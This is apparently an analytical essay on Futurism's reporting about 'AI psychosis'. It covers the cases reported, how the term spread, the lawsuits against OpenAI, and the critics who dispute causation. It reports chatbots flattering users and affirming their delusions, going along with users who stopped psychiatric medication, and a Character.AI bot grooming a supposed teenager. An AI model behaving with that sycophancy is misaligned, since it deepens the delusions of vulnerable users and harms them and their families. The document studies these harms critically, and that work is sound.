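# Maggie Harrison Dupré's reporting on chatbot harm: its influence and its critics

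## What Futurism reported up to June 2025, and what it said about cause

Maggie Harrison Dupré is a senior staff writer at Futurism, an online science and technology magazine. In June 2025 she published two investigations into people who became delusional while using chatbots, especially OpenAI's ChatGPT: *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* and *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"*. Relatives and friends told her of lost jobs, broken marriages, stays in psychiatric hospitals and an arrest. Rolling Stone and the New York Times reported similar cases that spring and summer, and by autumn "AI psychosis" was a common name for them. Critics have since objected to the name and to the suggestion that chatbots cause the condition.

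Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It can include delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) and disorganised thinking. A delusion is a false belief that someone keeps despite the evidence, and it can occur without the other features of psychosis. "AI psychosis", or "ChatGPT psychosis" in some early reports, is an informal name, not a diagnosis. It covers delusions or psychosis that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot contributed. Most of the reporting blames sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

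### Earlier work on Character.AI

Dupré made her name with an investigation of AI-generated authors with invented biographies at Sports Illustrated. Her staff page, Futurism's *Maggie Harrison Dupré*, lists a 2024 Mirror Award for it from Syracuse University's Newhouse School. From late 2024 she wrote repeatedly about Character.AI, a service on which users talk to chatbots with assigned personalities. That October, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, had sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its bots. The headlines in Futurism's *More from Maggie Harrison Dupré* show that her stories covered suicide-themed bots, bots that promoted anorexia, and bots that imitated real school shooters and their victims.

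She reported that series by testing the product. For *Kid-Friendly AI Platform Character.AI Is Hosting Pedophile Bots That Groom Users* (2024), Futurism posed as a 15-year-old and talked to a bot whose public profile advertised "pedophilic and abusive tendencies". The bot's replies flattered the supposed teenager, urged secrecy and turned sexual. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a professor of cyberforensics at Purdue University, read the logs and identified the bot's behaviour as grooming. Character.AI then removed the profiles Futurism had flagged, except for one, which disappeared after a second enquiry.

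Anyone with an account could have repeated that test, but readers couldn't check the June 2025 stories that way. Those stories described harm to particular people over weeks or months, and Dupré learned of it largely from people who had witnessed it.

### The name before June 2025

The idea that chatbots might feed delusions predates Futurism's reporting. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatric researcher at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, raised it in a 2023 editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. In a passage that Futurism later quoted, he wrote that chatbot conversations are so realistic that users easily get the impression of a real person at the other end, while knowing that there is none. He thought it likely that this dissonance could fuel delusions, but limited the claim to people already prone to psychosis.

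The phrase "Chatgpt induced psychosis" came from the title of a Reddit thread that a 27-year-old teacher started in the spring of 2025. She wrote that her partner believed ChatGPT was giving him the answers to the universe, and in his chat logs she had found it addressing him as if he were a messiah. On 4 May, Rolling Stone published an article by Miles Klee built around the thread. In the extract that Mind Matters reproduces, Klee describes replies full of similar stories about partners and relatives. The teacher told him that the change had taken four or five weeks, according to the interview passage in FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025). Her partner had started by using ChatGPT to organise his day.

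Futurism's first contribution was a summary of Klee's article, Victor Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*. It appeared within days of the original, and a blog, the Guild of Scientific Troubadours, was already quoting it on 10 May in *Growing worry over "ChatGPT-induced psychosis"* (2025). Tangermann opens by saying that ChatGPT may be driving "countless" users into "ChatGPT-induced psychosis". Two sentences later he makes the much weaker claim that the chatbot mirrors and worsens mental health problems people already have. He also wrongly attributes the teacher's remarks about "spiritual jargon", and the names "spiral starchild" and "river walker" that ChatGPT had given her partner, to a different woman, a 41-year-old nonprofit worker whose marriage had ended.

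Klee came to prefer the term "delusions" to "psychosis." He said on KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions* that a psychiatrist had pointed out to him that "psychosis" was not quite accurate.

Tangermann's summary included an appeal for readers to send in their own experiences, anonymously if they wished, and both of Dupré's June investigations had a similar appeal.

### The investigation of 10 June

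Both June investigations in Futurism's *ai psychosis* index carry Dupré's byline. In the first, she described roughly ten people, some at length and some in half a sentence. One man called ChatGPT "Mama", declared himself the messiah of a new AI religion and got tattoos of spiritual symbols it had generated. Another wanted help with a screenplay and within weeks believed that he and the chatbot had a mission to save the planet from climate disaster. A woman going through a breakup saw signs from a higher power in passing cars and spam emails. A man who came to believe in plots by spy groups and human traffickers cut off everyone who tried to help him and became homeless.

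Other cases were less clearly psychotic. One woman had taken up flat-earth arguments and another had taken up the QAnon conspiracy theory. The article groups these cases with the breakdowns, but it describes each in only a sentence or two, so it is hard to tell whether either woman was ill.

Nearly all of this came from former spouses, siblings, parents and friends, none of whom Dupré named. Some also gave her screenshots. In one exchange, ChatGPT wrote to a man that there was evidence the FBI was targeting him and that he could reach secret CIA files with his mind. Its replies compared him to Jesus, assured him he was not crazy and steered him away from mental health support. Such screenshots are the firmest evidence in the piece. They show what ChatGPT wrote to someone who already seemed unwell, but not how he reached that state.

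Two psychiatrists read the material. Nina Vasan of Stanford University called the chatbot's replies "incredibly sycophantic" and said they were making delusions worse. Ragy Girgis, who studies psychosis at Columbia University, said nobody should feed a psychotic person's ideas in this way. Both were judging the replies, and Dupré does not report that anyone examined the users.

Girgis was most worried by a woman with schizophrenia who had been stable on medication for years. According to her sister, she began using ChatGPT heavily, said it had told her she was not schizophrenic, and stopped taking her prescription. Noor Al-Sibai covered the case again the same week, with reporting help from Dupré, in *ChatGPT Is Telling People With Psychiatric Problems to Go Off Their Meds*. The sister added that the woman used ChatGPT to confirm the harms of her drugs, including side effects she had not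 had. Al-Sibai mentioned other stories of people who gave up medication because a chatbot told them to, but quoted no transcript of a chatbot giving that instruction, so the headline relies on what relatives said.

Dupré asked OpenAI whether it knew that users were having breakdowns, whether it had changed the product in response, and whether it would continue to let people use ChatGPT as a therapist. The company sent a short statement that did not directly answer any of these questions. It said it had built in safeguards to reduce the chance of reinforcing harmful ideas and was working to better recognize sensitive situations.

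### The investigation of 28 June

The second article covers fewer cases in more detail. One woman said her husband had turned to ChatGPT about twelve weeks earlier for help with a permaculture and construction project. After some philosophical conversations, he believed he had created a sentient AI and "broken" mathematics and physics. He stopped sleeping, lost weight and lost his job. When his wife found him in immediate danger of suicide, a friend called an ambulance. He went to the emergency room and from there was involuntarily committed to a psychiatric facility. She said he had no history of mania, delusion or psychosis.

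A man in his early 40s gave his own account, which is unusual in this reporting. He too reported no earlier mental illness. He had started a stressful new job and wanted ChatGPT to speed up the paperwork. Ten days later he was in his back garden, trying to speak backwards through time to a police officer. His wife had called the emergency services, but he then had a moment of clarity and admitted himself to hospital.

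The two other people Dupré described at length had long-standing diagnoses. A woman in her late 30s with bipolar disorder had wanted help with an e-book; her friends said she now called herself a prophet, had stopped her medication and had closed her business. A man in his early 30s with schizophrenia had formed a romantic relationship with Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot that runs on OpenAI's technology. He also stopped his medication. In extensive chat logs, he told Copilot that he had stopped and that he did not want to sleep, while its replies professed love and affirmed his delusions. In early June police arrested him for a non-violent offence, and he spent a few weeks in jail before he moved to a mental health facility.

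He is the only jailed person the article describes. As far as a reader can tell, the headline's "Jailed After Spiraling Into 'ChatGPT Psychosis'" is therefore based on a man who was using a different product and already had schizophrenia. Futurism wrote that it had heard "numerous" stories of commitment or jail, so there may have been others. The article also mentions a Florida man whom police shot dead after an intense relationship with ChatGPT, but the New York Times and Rolling Stone reported that case, and Rolling Stone obtained his chat logs.

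Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, who specialises in psychosis, reviewed details of the cases and some of the conversations. He said he had seen similar patients in his own practice. He agreed that "delusional psychosis" was an accurate term for the condition, even in people with no serious psychiatric history, and he stressed the word "delusional".

Dupré's one piece of evidence here that did not depend on families was a Stanford study. Researchers led by the doctoral student Jared Moore tested how therapy chatbots and ChatGPT responded to simulated users in crisis. The chatbots often failed to tell delusion from reality. When a simulated user claimed to be dead, a belief psychiatrists call Cotard's syndrome, ChatGPT sympathised with how overwhelming that must feel and did not contest the claim. The experiment supports the claim that chatbots go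 along with delusions, but it involved no real patients, so it could not measure how such replies affect people.

OpenAI answered at greater length this time. It acknowledged that people were forming bonds with ChatGPT and that the stakes were higher for vulnerable users, and said it was working to reduce the ways the product "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior". The word "existing" implies that the problem began with the user. The company had also hired a full-time clinical psychiatrist. It had no advice for families with a relative in crisis. Microsoft sent one sentence about continuing to strengthen its safety filters.

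### What the articles claimed about cause

In the first article, Dupré asked whether people were breaking down because they had become obsessed with ChatGPT, or becoming obsessed because they were breaking down. She wrote that the answer is "likely somewhere in between". She relied on Girgis, who compared a chatbot's influence to peer pressure and thought it could push an already vulnerable person into a breakdown. This is a fairly modest claim that chatbots amplify existing problems. Some of her sources went further. One woman said ChatGPT had accelerated and compounded her partner's breakdown without being its only cause, while another family was certain their relative would never have become ill without it, though nobody can check that from a single case.

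The rest of the article holds OpenAI more responsible than "somewhere in between" suggests. Dupré wrote that OpenAI had everything it needed to find and fix the problem long ago, and that a person messaging compulsively in a crisis is in many ways the perfect customer for a firm that counts users and hours. Vasan agreed about the incentive, but neither offered internal documents or usage data to show that it had shaped OpenAI's decisions. The argument about product design is stronger because the screenshots offer some evidence for it. In them, ChatGPT's memory feature had carried names of friends and relatives from one conversation into the next, where they appeared in stories about trafficking rings and Egyptian gods. Vasan thought this would reinforce a delusion over time.

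"Online, it's clear that the phenomenon is extremely widespread," Dupré wrote. She cited Rolling Stone's article, a mass of strange posts on social media, and an AI forum on Reddit that had banned such posts. She didn't say how many people were affected or how many users the cases were drawn from, so no rate could be calculated. The volume of posts doesn't show how many people were affected either, because a few people can write a great many. Three months later, on *Depresh Mode Ep. 227* (2025), a Maximum Fun podcast about mental health, she said that there were no data and that she couldn't give a number. She still held that severity had risen after April 2025, when an update gave ChatGPT memory across chats, but that too was an impression from her reporting.

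The second article focused more on people with no known psychiatric history. If a chatbot made such people psychotic, the modest claim about amplification would not be enough to explain their cases. But the evidence that the two men had no such history comes only from one man's wife and the other man himself, and a first psychotic episode by definition has none before it. One man had also stopped sleeping, and the other had just started a high-stress job. Either could be a cause, an early symptom or neither. Dupré mostly describes the order of events, writing that people fell into crisis "after talking to AI".

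For people with existing diagnoses, a chatbot can cause harm in a more ordinary way than by introducing delusions. If it encourages someone to stop taking antipsychotic medication, or goes along with the decision, it can contribute to a relapse. But a relapse already under way can also lead a person to stop the medication and stay up all night with a chatbot. The Copilot logs show how the software responded to the man's decision, and that response is serious in itself, but the published account does not establish whether he was already relapsing.

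Dupré later described the process on Maximum Fun's podcast using an old idea from psychiatrists, *folie à deux*, a delusion that two people share. She said the false belief may appear first in the chatbot's output and pass to the user, or the user may already hold it and the chatbot may amplify it.

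## How the reporting and the name "AI psychosis" spread from July 2025

Other sites took up Dupré's second June investigation almost at once, mostly by repeating her cases. Slashdot, a technology news site built around readers' comments, credited Futurism and quoted it at length on 28 June, the day the article came out. Slashdot's *People Are Being Committed After Spiraling Into 'ChatGPT Psychosis'* also included passages from the first investigation, so it presented the committed husband and the FBI screenshots as part of one story. One commenter dismissed it as vague anecdotes and asked for statistics. Another wrote that a disturbed mind will always find an outlet, such as a dog's commands or a Ouija board, and someone replied that neither of those forms sentences and talks back.

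In July the conservative site RedState retold two of the cases, again with credit, but interpreted them differently. *Some People Are Falling Into a Strange Psychosis After Using AI* attributed to Futurism the view that such stories are rare, although Dupré had called the phenomenon "extremely widespread". Dupré had held OpenAI responsible, but RedState's writer blamed the user, whom he compared to someone who switches on a drill press and puts a hand under the bit. He proposed educating the public about how chatbots mirror their users. To demonstrate the mirroring, he and his wife each asked ChatGPT about taking their two-year-old to a fireworks show. She asked whether the child would like it, he asked whether it was wise, and the answers differed accordingly.

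A syndicated column by Parmy Olson (2025), a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, brought one of Dupré's interviews to more readers. The Taipei Times ran the column on 7 July. In the Butler Eagle reprint, Olson quoted the Columbia psychiatrist Ragy Girgis, who "recently told Futurism" that a chatbot's flattery could "fan the flames" of psychosis in vulnerable users. She used the quote in a broader argument about loneliness, dependency and lost critical thinking. In the version published by The Star in Malaysia, *ChatGPT's mental health costs are adding up* (2025), she conceded that the evidence was anecdotal but thought it deserved more attention from lawmakers and technology companies. She also interviewed Meetali Jain, a lawyer who proposed borrowing ideas from family law to regulate chatbots. Jain's organisation, the Tech Justice Law Project, sued OpenAI four months later.

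Larger outlets tended to use Futurism as one source among several. A TIME explainer on AI psychosis, for example, linked to a Futurism article alongside articles from the New York Times, Rolling Stone and The Independent. The hosts of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that criticizes inflated claims about AI, interviewed Dupré about chatbot therapists and called her reporting "groundbreaking" in the notes to the episode, *The Robo-Therapist Will See You Now*.

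### What other newsrooms found for themselves

Rolling Stone's article on spiritual delusions came out five weeks before Dupré's first investigation. The New York Times published its own article on 13 June, three days after hers, which left little time for it to grow out of her work. The Times later reported on Allan Brooks, an Ontario recruiter. Over three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT's replies persuaded him that he had cracked cryptographic codes with newly invented mathematics. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported on Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man who believed he had worked out how to travel faster than light. Brooks and Irwin gave their names, and both later went to court, so their cases are much easier to examine than those of Dupré's anonymous sources.

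The Times also reported on OpenAI's internal decisions, about which Dupré's June articles had no evidence. According to a passage from the Times investigation reproduced in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, after a study with the lab, OpenAI's safety researchers considered nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The idea lapsed until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. Staff doubts about the research were therefore at least one cause of the delay besides commercial incentive.

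OpenAI announced break reminders in August. Gizmodo reported in *The Era of 'AI Psychosis' is Here. Are You a Possible Victim?* that the announcement followed mounting online criticism. By then that criticism drew on work from at least four newsrooms, and nothing shows that Dupré's articles in particular were the cause.

### The alarm over Geoff Lewis's posts

On 15 July Geoff Lewis, managing partner of the investment firm Bedrock and a major backer of OpenAI, posted a video on X claiming that a hidden "non-governmental system" had harmed more than 7,000 people and "extinguished" twelve lives. He posted screenshots of ChatGPT's replies to support his claims. Joe Wilkins covered the posts for Futurism in *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis*, with reporting help from Dupré. Wilkins cautioned that it is hard to judge a public figure's mental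 health from afar. Lewis did not answer his request for comment. Jason Calacanis, who co-hosts a podcast about start-ups, said he couldn't tell whether Lewis was ill or doing performance art.

Wilkins himself drew the link to Futurism's earlier stories. Lewis's talk of "recursion", "mirrors" and "signals" reminded him of the messages that families had described to its reporters. Others in the industry reached a similar view, but none of the posts he quotes mentions Futurism. Max Spero, an AI entrepreneur, said this was the first time "AI-induced psychosis" had affected someone so well respected and successful.

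Wilkins's *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes* collected more reactions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about advanced AI, conceded that Lewis was probably unusually susceptible, but still took the episode as evidence against the comforting belief that only people of low status are at risk. Cyril Zakka, a medical doctor at the AI company Hugging Face, compared the pattern to *folie à deux*, some weeks before Dupré made the same comparison on a podcast. In Zakka's version, the person starts the delusion and the chatbot acts as the suggestible partner.

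Jeremy Howard, a digital fellow at Stanford, gave the most useful explanation, because anyone could check it against the screenshots. Their format closely matched that of stories on the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction site of more than 30 million words where writers invent horror stories in the style of classified laboratory reports. Howard reasoned that Lewis had happened to use phrases typical of that fiction, that ChatGPT continued in the same style, and that its replies led him to write more prompts of the same kind. This explains the sinister file numbers and "containment" language without Lewis having discovered any secret. It doesn't establish whether Lewis was ill, and nobody quoted in either article had examined him.

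The episode brought the subject to the attention of people who build and finance chatbots. Until then, Wilkins wrote, the industry had said little about it, though "we and our colleagues elsewhere in the tech media" had covered the problem for months. The Daily Dot used the name "ChatGPT psychosis" in discussing Lewis. At Futurism, Tangermann returned to Lewis's posts in *It Doesn't Take Much Conversation for ChatGPT to Suck Users Into Bizarre Conspiratorial Rabbit Holes*, under a subheading about whether this was how "ChatGPT psychosis" starts.

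### From "ChatGPT psychosis" to "AI psychosis"

Futurism's own headlines show the change of name. Dupré's article of 28 June had "ChatGPT Psychosis" in its title. Her next one in Futurism's index, from the second half of July, is "Support Group Launches for People Suffering 'AI Psychosis'". The blog BoingBoing picked up that story, with credit, on 25 July. Bellamy (2025), in *Digital delusions*, used the new name in his opening and wrote that the condition "comes from" spending too much time with a chatbot. Both names were in use that month, and Wilkins's second article on Lewis used "ChatGPT psychosis".

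The broader term fitted the cases better, because one of the men in Dupré's June article had been using Microsoft's Copilot, and the support group soon included people affected by Google's Gemini and the companion app Replika. But there is no good evidence that Futurism invented it. Bryan Lehrer writes in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, a 2026 essay on the term's history, that nobody credits a single person or outlet with coining it. Gizmodo attributed it to mental health professionals, while The Washington Post described it as a phrase that became popular online, like "brain rot" or "doomscrolling". The Post's account fits the earlier history better, since "Chatgpt induced psychosis" was the title of a Reddit thread before any of these articles appeared.

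Clinicians then gave the name some authority. In August Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, posted on social media that he had seen a dozen people hospitalized after "losing touch with reality because of AI". Futurism reported the post. The Association of Health Care Journalists' glossary entry for "AI Psychosis" cites that article for Sakata's dozen patients, and Mashable for symptoms and his fuller opinion. He was much more guarded with Mashable, saying that AI may not cause psychosis but can "supercharge vulnerabilities".

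Futurism reported Sakata's count secondhand. The Washington Post interviewed him that month for an article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *What is 'AI psychosis' and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?*. He told the Post that he had admitted all twelve patients so far that year. Most had described their chatbot use to him and shown him transcripts, and relatives had reported it in the remaining cases. His account is first-hand clinical observation, which Dupré's family sources could not offer, but it comes from one doctor and has no comparison group. In the same article, Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at Stanford's medical school, said the term "AI psychosis" described a real and worrying pattern.

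Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, also used the language in August, writing that he was increasingly concerned about "what is becoming known as the 'psychosis risk'". His wording suggests that the phrase was already in general circulation, and he did not attribute it to Futurism.

By 2026 people were also using the name as a joke. On 30 April Lehrer went to an event called the "AI Psychosis Summit", hoping to learn about the condition, and found a crude deepfake video of public figures playing at the entrance. In response, he held his own discussion. Nearly a hundred people asked to come, and about twenty did, including psychiatrists who treat such patients and people who said they had experienced the condition. Lehrer describes a loose sense of the term that covers almost any unhealthy absorption in AI, such as letting a chatbot do one's thinking or losing the ability to read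 closely, none of which involves losing contact with reality. The phrase's popularity in 2026 therefore doesn't reliably show how many people became ill.

### The support group

Dupré's July article described an online group for people who had been through these episodes and for their relatives. She wrote about it again late in 2025, when nearly 200 people had joined, up from about two dozen active members in July. The group operates through the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation founded by Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old from Quebec. One of his relatives had spent weeks in hospital under a court order after intense use of ChatGPT.

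Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* dates the project to the summer of 2025. But The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* puts it in March, while Brisson's uncle was still in hospital, and adds that Brisson collected other people's stories on Reddit. Both may be right if he began gathering cases before there was a group. Brooks, whose crisis began only in May, describes himself as one of the group's first four members. Another of the four, a moderator who goes by "Dex", had gone to Reddit for answers after his wife, whom he is now divorcing, started talking to what she believed were spiritual beings inside ChatGPT.

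The group doesn't claim to provide therapy. New members write an introduction and read everyone else's, and Brooks says the similarity of the stories weakens people's belief that their own chatbot is special. He and Brisson told Dupré that this works best on people who already have doubts. Scientific delusions are easier to dispel than spiritual ones, because someone can show that the mathematics is wrong. Early on, some people joined while still deep in a delusion and posted long AI-written messages defending it, so moderators now interview applicants by video call. They also opened a separate channel for families, who can find it painful to hear a stranger half-believe the same things as a missing spouse. The evidence that the group helps comes from its own moderators and members. Brooks says he gets as many emails from people insisting the delusion was true as from people seeking help.

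In the documented cases, people found the group through news coverage from outlets other than Futurism. Michigan Public (2026) reports that James, now a moderator, read about Brooks and the group in the New York Times. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer who believed he and ChatGPT were teaching other models to feel empathy, saw Brooks on CNN. The Pulitzer Center describes "Jim", a user of the chatbot Grok, who learned of the group from a news article. Dupré gave the group early publicity and later found sources there. Brisson, Brooks, Dex and Nicholls are the main voices in her later article. Brooks also appears in the Times, on CNN and public radio, and in The Hustle, so these reports repeat a single case.

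By the time of Dupré's second article, Brisson's Human Line Project had collected nearly 250 claims of harm, including lost money, broken families and deaths. The claims came from people who sought the group out, so they can't show how common the problem is. The group had also begun helping universities in the United States and Britain with research, talking to lawmakers in the United States and Canada, and working with lawyers on cases against technology companies.

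### Lawsuits

On 6 November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. According to Fortune (2025), the suits concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Brooks and Irwin were among the plaintiffs. Other newspapers had already told both men's stories, and direct use of Futurism's reporting in their complaints is hard to find.

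Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Brooks does not cite Futurism in its statement of facts. His lawyers relied on his chat logs, OpenAI's published statements and an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. Brooks had asked ChatGPT more than fifty times whether his discoveries were real, and it reassured him each time. Adler ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on more than 200 messages that ChatGPT sent Brooks in one long conversation. They flagged 83% of the messages for excessive validation and about 86% for unwavering agreement. Brooks began to recover when he described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were true near zero.

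The lawyers claim in one heading that ChatGPT and similar products "Cause AI Psychosis in Unsuspecting Users", but elsewhere they call the term non-clinical and prefer "AI-related delusional disorder", because the patients have delusions. They quote Suleyman's remark about "psychosis risk" as a sign that the industry knew of the danger. The complaint is advocacy and is not always careful. A paragraph on the harm to Brooks refers to the loss of "her job and apartment", apparently carried over from another plaintiff's case. OpenAI responded, according to Dupré, that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and point people towards real-world help.

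The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Irwin cites the Wall Street Journal's coverage of his story and draws on medical records, which Dupré's June articles did not have. Irwin, who is autistic and had no psychiatric history, spent 63 days in hospital between May and August 2025. His lawyers say a psychiatrist diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". They also count 1,460 messages to ChatGPT over two days in May, compared with his usual five or so a day. Such records can establish the order of events much better than a relative's memory, but they leave the cause open to argument, since Irwin had gone days without sleep before the heaviest use.

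The Tech Justice Law Project's website lists Futurism's "How ChatGPT Sent a Man to the Hospital" among its press coverage, alongside pieces from the Wall Street Journal, ABC News and Vice. Frank Landymore wrote that article, not Dupré, and its inclusion shows only that the lawyers noticed the coverage. In February 2026 one of the cases joined similar suits in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco.

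Litigation has influenced Dupré's work in turn. In April 2026, her article *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* reported a suit that a San Francisco woman had filed the week before. The woman alleged that ChatGPT had fed her stalker's delusions and that OpenAI had failed to act on her pleas. Most of Dupré's Character.AI series had also followed a lawsuit, the one filed by Megan Garcia.

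### Letters from state officials and new laws

Pressure on regulators began before the June articles. Gizmodo reported that the American Psychological Association met the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, in February 2025 to ask for action on chatbots that act as unlicensed therapists. The commission also received a growing number of complaints from ChatGPT users in the months before Gizmodo's August article, some of which described delusions.

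State attorneys general first acted together on chatbots to protect children. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states in demanding companies end predatory AI interactions with kids* announces a letter to twelve companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and minors. It highlights internal Meta documents that allowed the company's assistant to flirt with children as young as eight. Dupré had reported on similar behaviour by Character.AI's bots in 2024, but the announcement doesn't mention her work.

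Another letter, in December 2025, was much closer to the subject of her June articles. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter to A.I. Software Companies* says the letter demanded stronger safeguards from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. In the text published by the Iowa Attorney General, the signatories list "hospitalizations for psychosis" and "other delusional spirals" among the harms, and say that sycophantic chatbots have hurt people with no earlier vulnerability as well as children, the elderly and the mentally ill. Dupré had reported such hospitalisations in June, but others had too by December, so the overlap does not show that the attorneys general relied on her.

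There is also no clear evidence that Dupré's reporting led to new state laws. California now requires chatbots to remind heavy users to take breaks, as Lehrer notes, and Illinois has banned AI therapy. The reading list for Dupré's interview on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 includes the Illinois law as news for the hosts to discuss with her, not as a result of her reporting.

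## The criticism: cause, selection and moral panic

Critics have mostly accepted that the people in Futurism's stories became ill. They dispute what caused the illness, how large the problem is and what to call it.

### Manipulation or amplification

Michael Halassa, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, begins his online essay *AI Psychosis? Not So Fast* by calling the investigative reporting "extraordinary", naming Futurism and the New York Times. But he objects to the framing in headlines, which he says describe chatbots as "causing" psychosis or "preying" on vulnerable minds, as if the software had intentions. In his view, a chatbot only generates text from earlier text, and users get back their own thinking in a more elaborate and articulate form.

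Halassa explains this by comparing chatbots with journals and online forums. Someone who fills journals with private theories gets no reply. On a forum, like-minded people encourage the theories, though somebody may object. A chatbot can take up any line of thought, develop it and add connections the person had not seen. Most people find that useful, but Halassa thinks it can destabilise someone whose grip on reality is already fragile. He tentatively suggests that those most at risk are isolated people, people prone to dissociation and people with schizotypal traits (a lasting tendency towards odd beliefs and magical thinking). He also concedes that some documented cases involve no apparent psychiatric history. If that holds up, he writes, psychosis may be emerging in previously healthy people.

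Halassa doesn't identify the headlines he dislikes. Neither of Dupré's June headlines contains the verbs he lists, but his references include another Futurism headline with the phrase "ChatGPT-Driven Psychosis", which is a claim about cause. The same objection applies to some of Dupré's own prose, such as her statement in the first June article that the AI "seethed" about NASA's budget to a woman drawn to flat-earth arguments. But she and Halassa hardly differ on the mechanism. Her source Ragy Girgis, like Halassa, had described amplification. Futurism used guarded wording above a later Dupré article, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in," delusional spirals.

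The real disagreement is about responsibility. In September 2025 Dupré told John Moe, the host of the Depresh Mode podcast, that a chatbot is a product and that its flattery, humanlike manner and memory are design features. A company can be responsible for those features even if the software has no intentions, so Halassa's point about intentions doesn't rebut her argument. One of his readers commented under the essay that some models are more sycophantic than others, and that people cling to those models. As an example, Dupré told Moe that when OpenAI introduced the cooler GPT-5, users attached to GPT-4o protested so strongly that the company quickly brought it back. She took this as a sign that features harmful to some users are good for business. The episode shows that many people wanted the warmer model, but not that it made any of them delusional.

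Halassa's other worry is social contagion. He suggests that coverage presenting chatbots as dangerous might lead some people to adopt the role of "AI victim" because it is easier to accept than a mental health problem of their own. He gives no examples. In *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* (2025), Hadas Gold of CNN later described a man whose understanding of his experience did change because of news coverage. James, a technology worker from upstate New York, believed that ChatGPT was sentient until he read the New York Times article about Allan Brooks and, about halfway through, recognised himself in it.

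In his case the coverage helped end the delusion, and he had chat logs from before he read it. Contagion can't explain messages typed months earlier. But it could affect how families remember the weeks before a breakdown, and Dupré's June articles depend heavily on such memories.

### The charge of moral panic

John Mac Ghlionn is blunter in The American Spectator's *A New Psychosis Consuming America*. He attacks the idea of "ChatGPT psychosis", the phrase in Dupré's second June headline, without naming Futurism. He writes that saying chatbots cause psychosis moves "from evidence into embellishment". His main example is a California lawyer with a documented history of psychosis who deteriorated after marathon sessions with ChatGPT, and whose wife recognised the signs. Mac Ghlionn complains that headlines blamed AI and left out the chronic illness, but he doesn't say which headlines he means.

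He also argues that people once feared the printing press, the telephone, television and video games, and that people in psychosis have always latched on to whatever was available, such as conspiracy tracts or manifestos. In his view, the props change but the illness does not. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, give a reason to doubt that a chatbot is just another prop. Its output mirrors the user's language, is made for that user and validates beliefs without testing them against reality. They propose that these features together could let a chatbot help to construct a delusion, which earlier technologies could not do. However, they present their "amplification spiral" as a framework for research.

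Mac Ghlionn's statistics don't help much with the question either. He cites a 62% rise in suicide among Americans aged 10 to 24 between 2007 and 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so it can't have contributed to that rise, but it could still have harmed particular adults in 2025. He grants that chatbots can "magnify existing struggles" and calls them "accelerants, not instigators", which is close to what Girgis told Dupré. The substantive dispute is therefore about people with no known history, whom Mac Ghlionn doesn't discuss.

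David Sacks, a technology investor who was then a White House adviser, rejected the concept of "AI psychosis" in August 2025 on All-In, the podcast he co-hosts. Gizmodo's *All-In Podcast Boys Poke Fun at Uber Founder's 'AI Psychosis'* reports that the hosts were joking about Travis Kalanick, the founder of Uber, who had told them in July that he was getting close to breakthroughs in quantum physics by talking to chatbots. Sacks asked whether the term just meant "people doing too much research", and likened the worry to the moral panic over social media. Kalanick's enthusiasm made this argument easy to win, but it doesn't address the hospital admissions in Dupré's articles. Gizmodo's writer thought there was probably some truth in what Sacks said, but also cited complaints to the Federal Trade Commission and OpenAI's own acknowledgement of a problem.

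A moral panic is alarm out of proportion to the evidence, so the charge depends on how common the harm is, which nobody knew. *The Rise of "AI Psychosis"*, written for a psychiatry podcast by the clinicians and researchers Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, cites a figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. If the chatbot made only one in 100,000 of them delusional, that would be 8,000 people, far more than any newsroom has described, yet the risk to a typical user would be tiny. With so many users, some would also become psychotic for unrelated reasons while using ChatGPT. A few dozen news stories are compatible with all of these possibilities, so there was no basis for Sacks to call the alarm excessive or for Dupré to call the phenomenon "extremely widespread".

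### How Futurism found its cases

The first June article appealed for readers' stories, asking whether "you or a loved one" had experienced a mental health crisis involving AI. People who answer such an appeal already believe that AI was involved. Users who had similar conversations and stayed well have no reason to write in, nor do families who blame a breakdown on drugs or stress. Cases gathered this way can show that such crises happen, but not how often, or whether chatbot users fare worse than anyone else.

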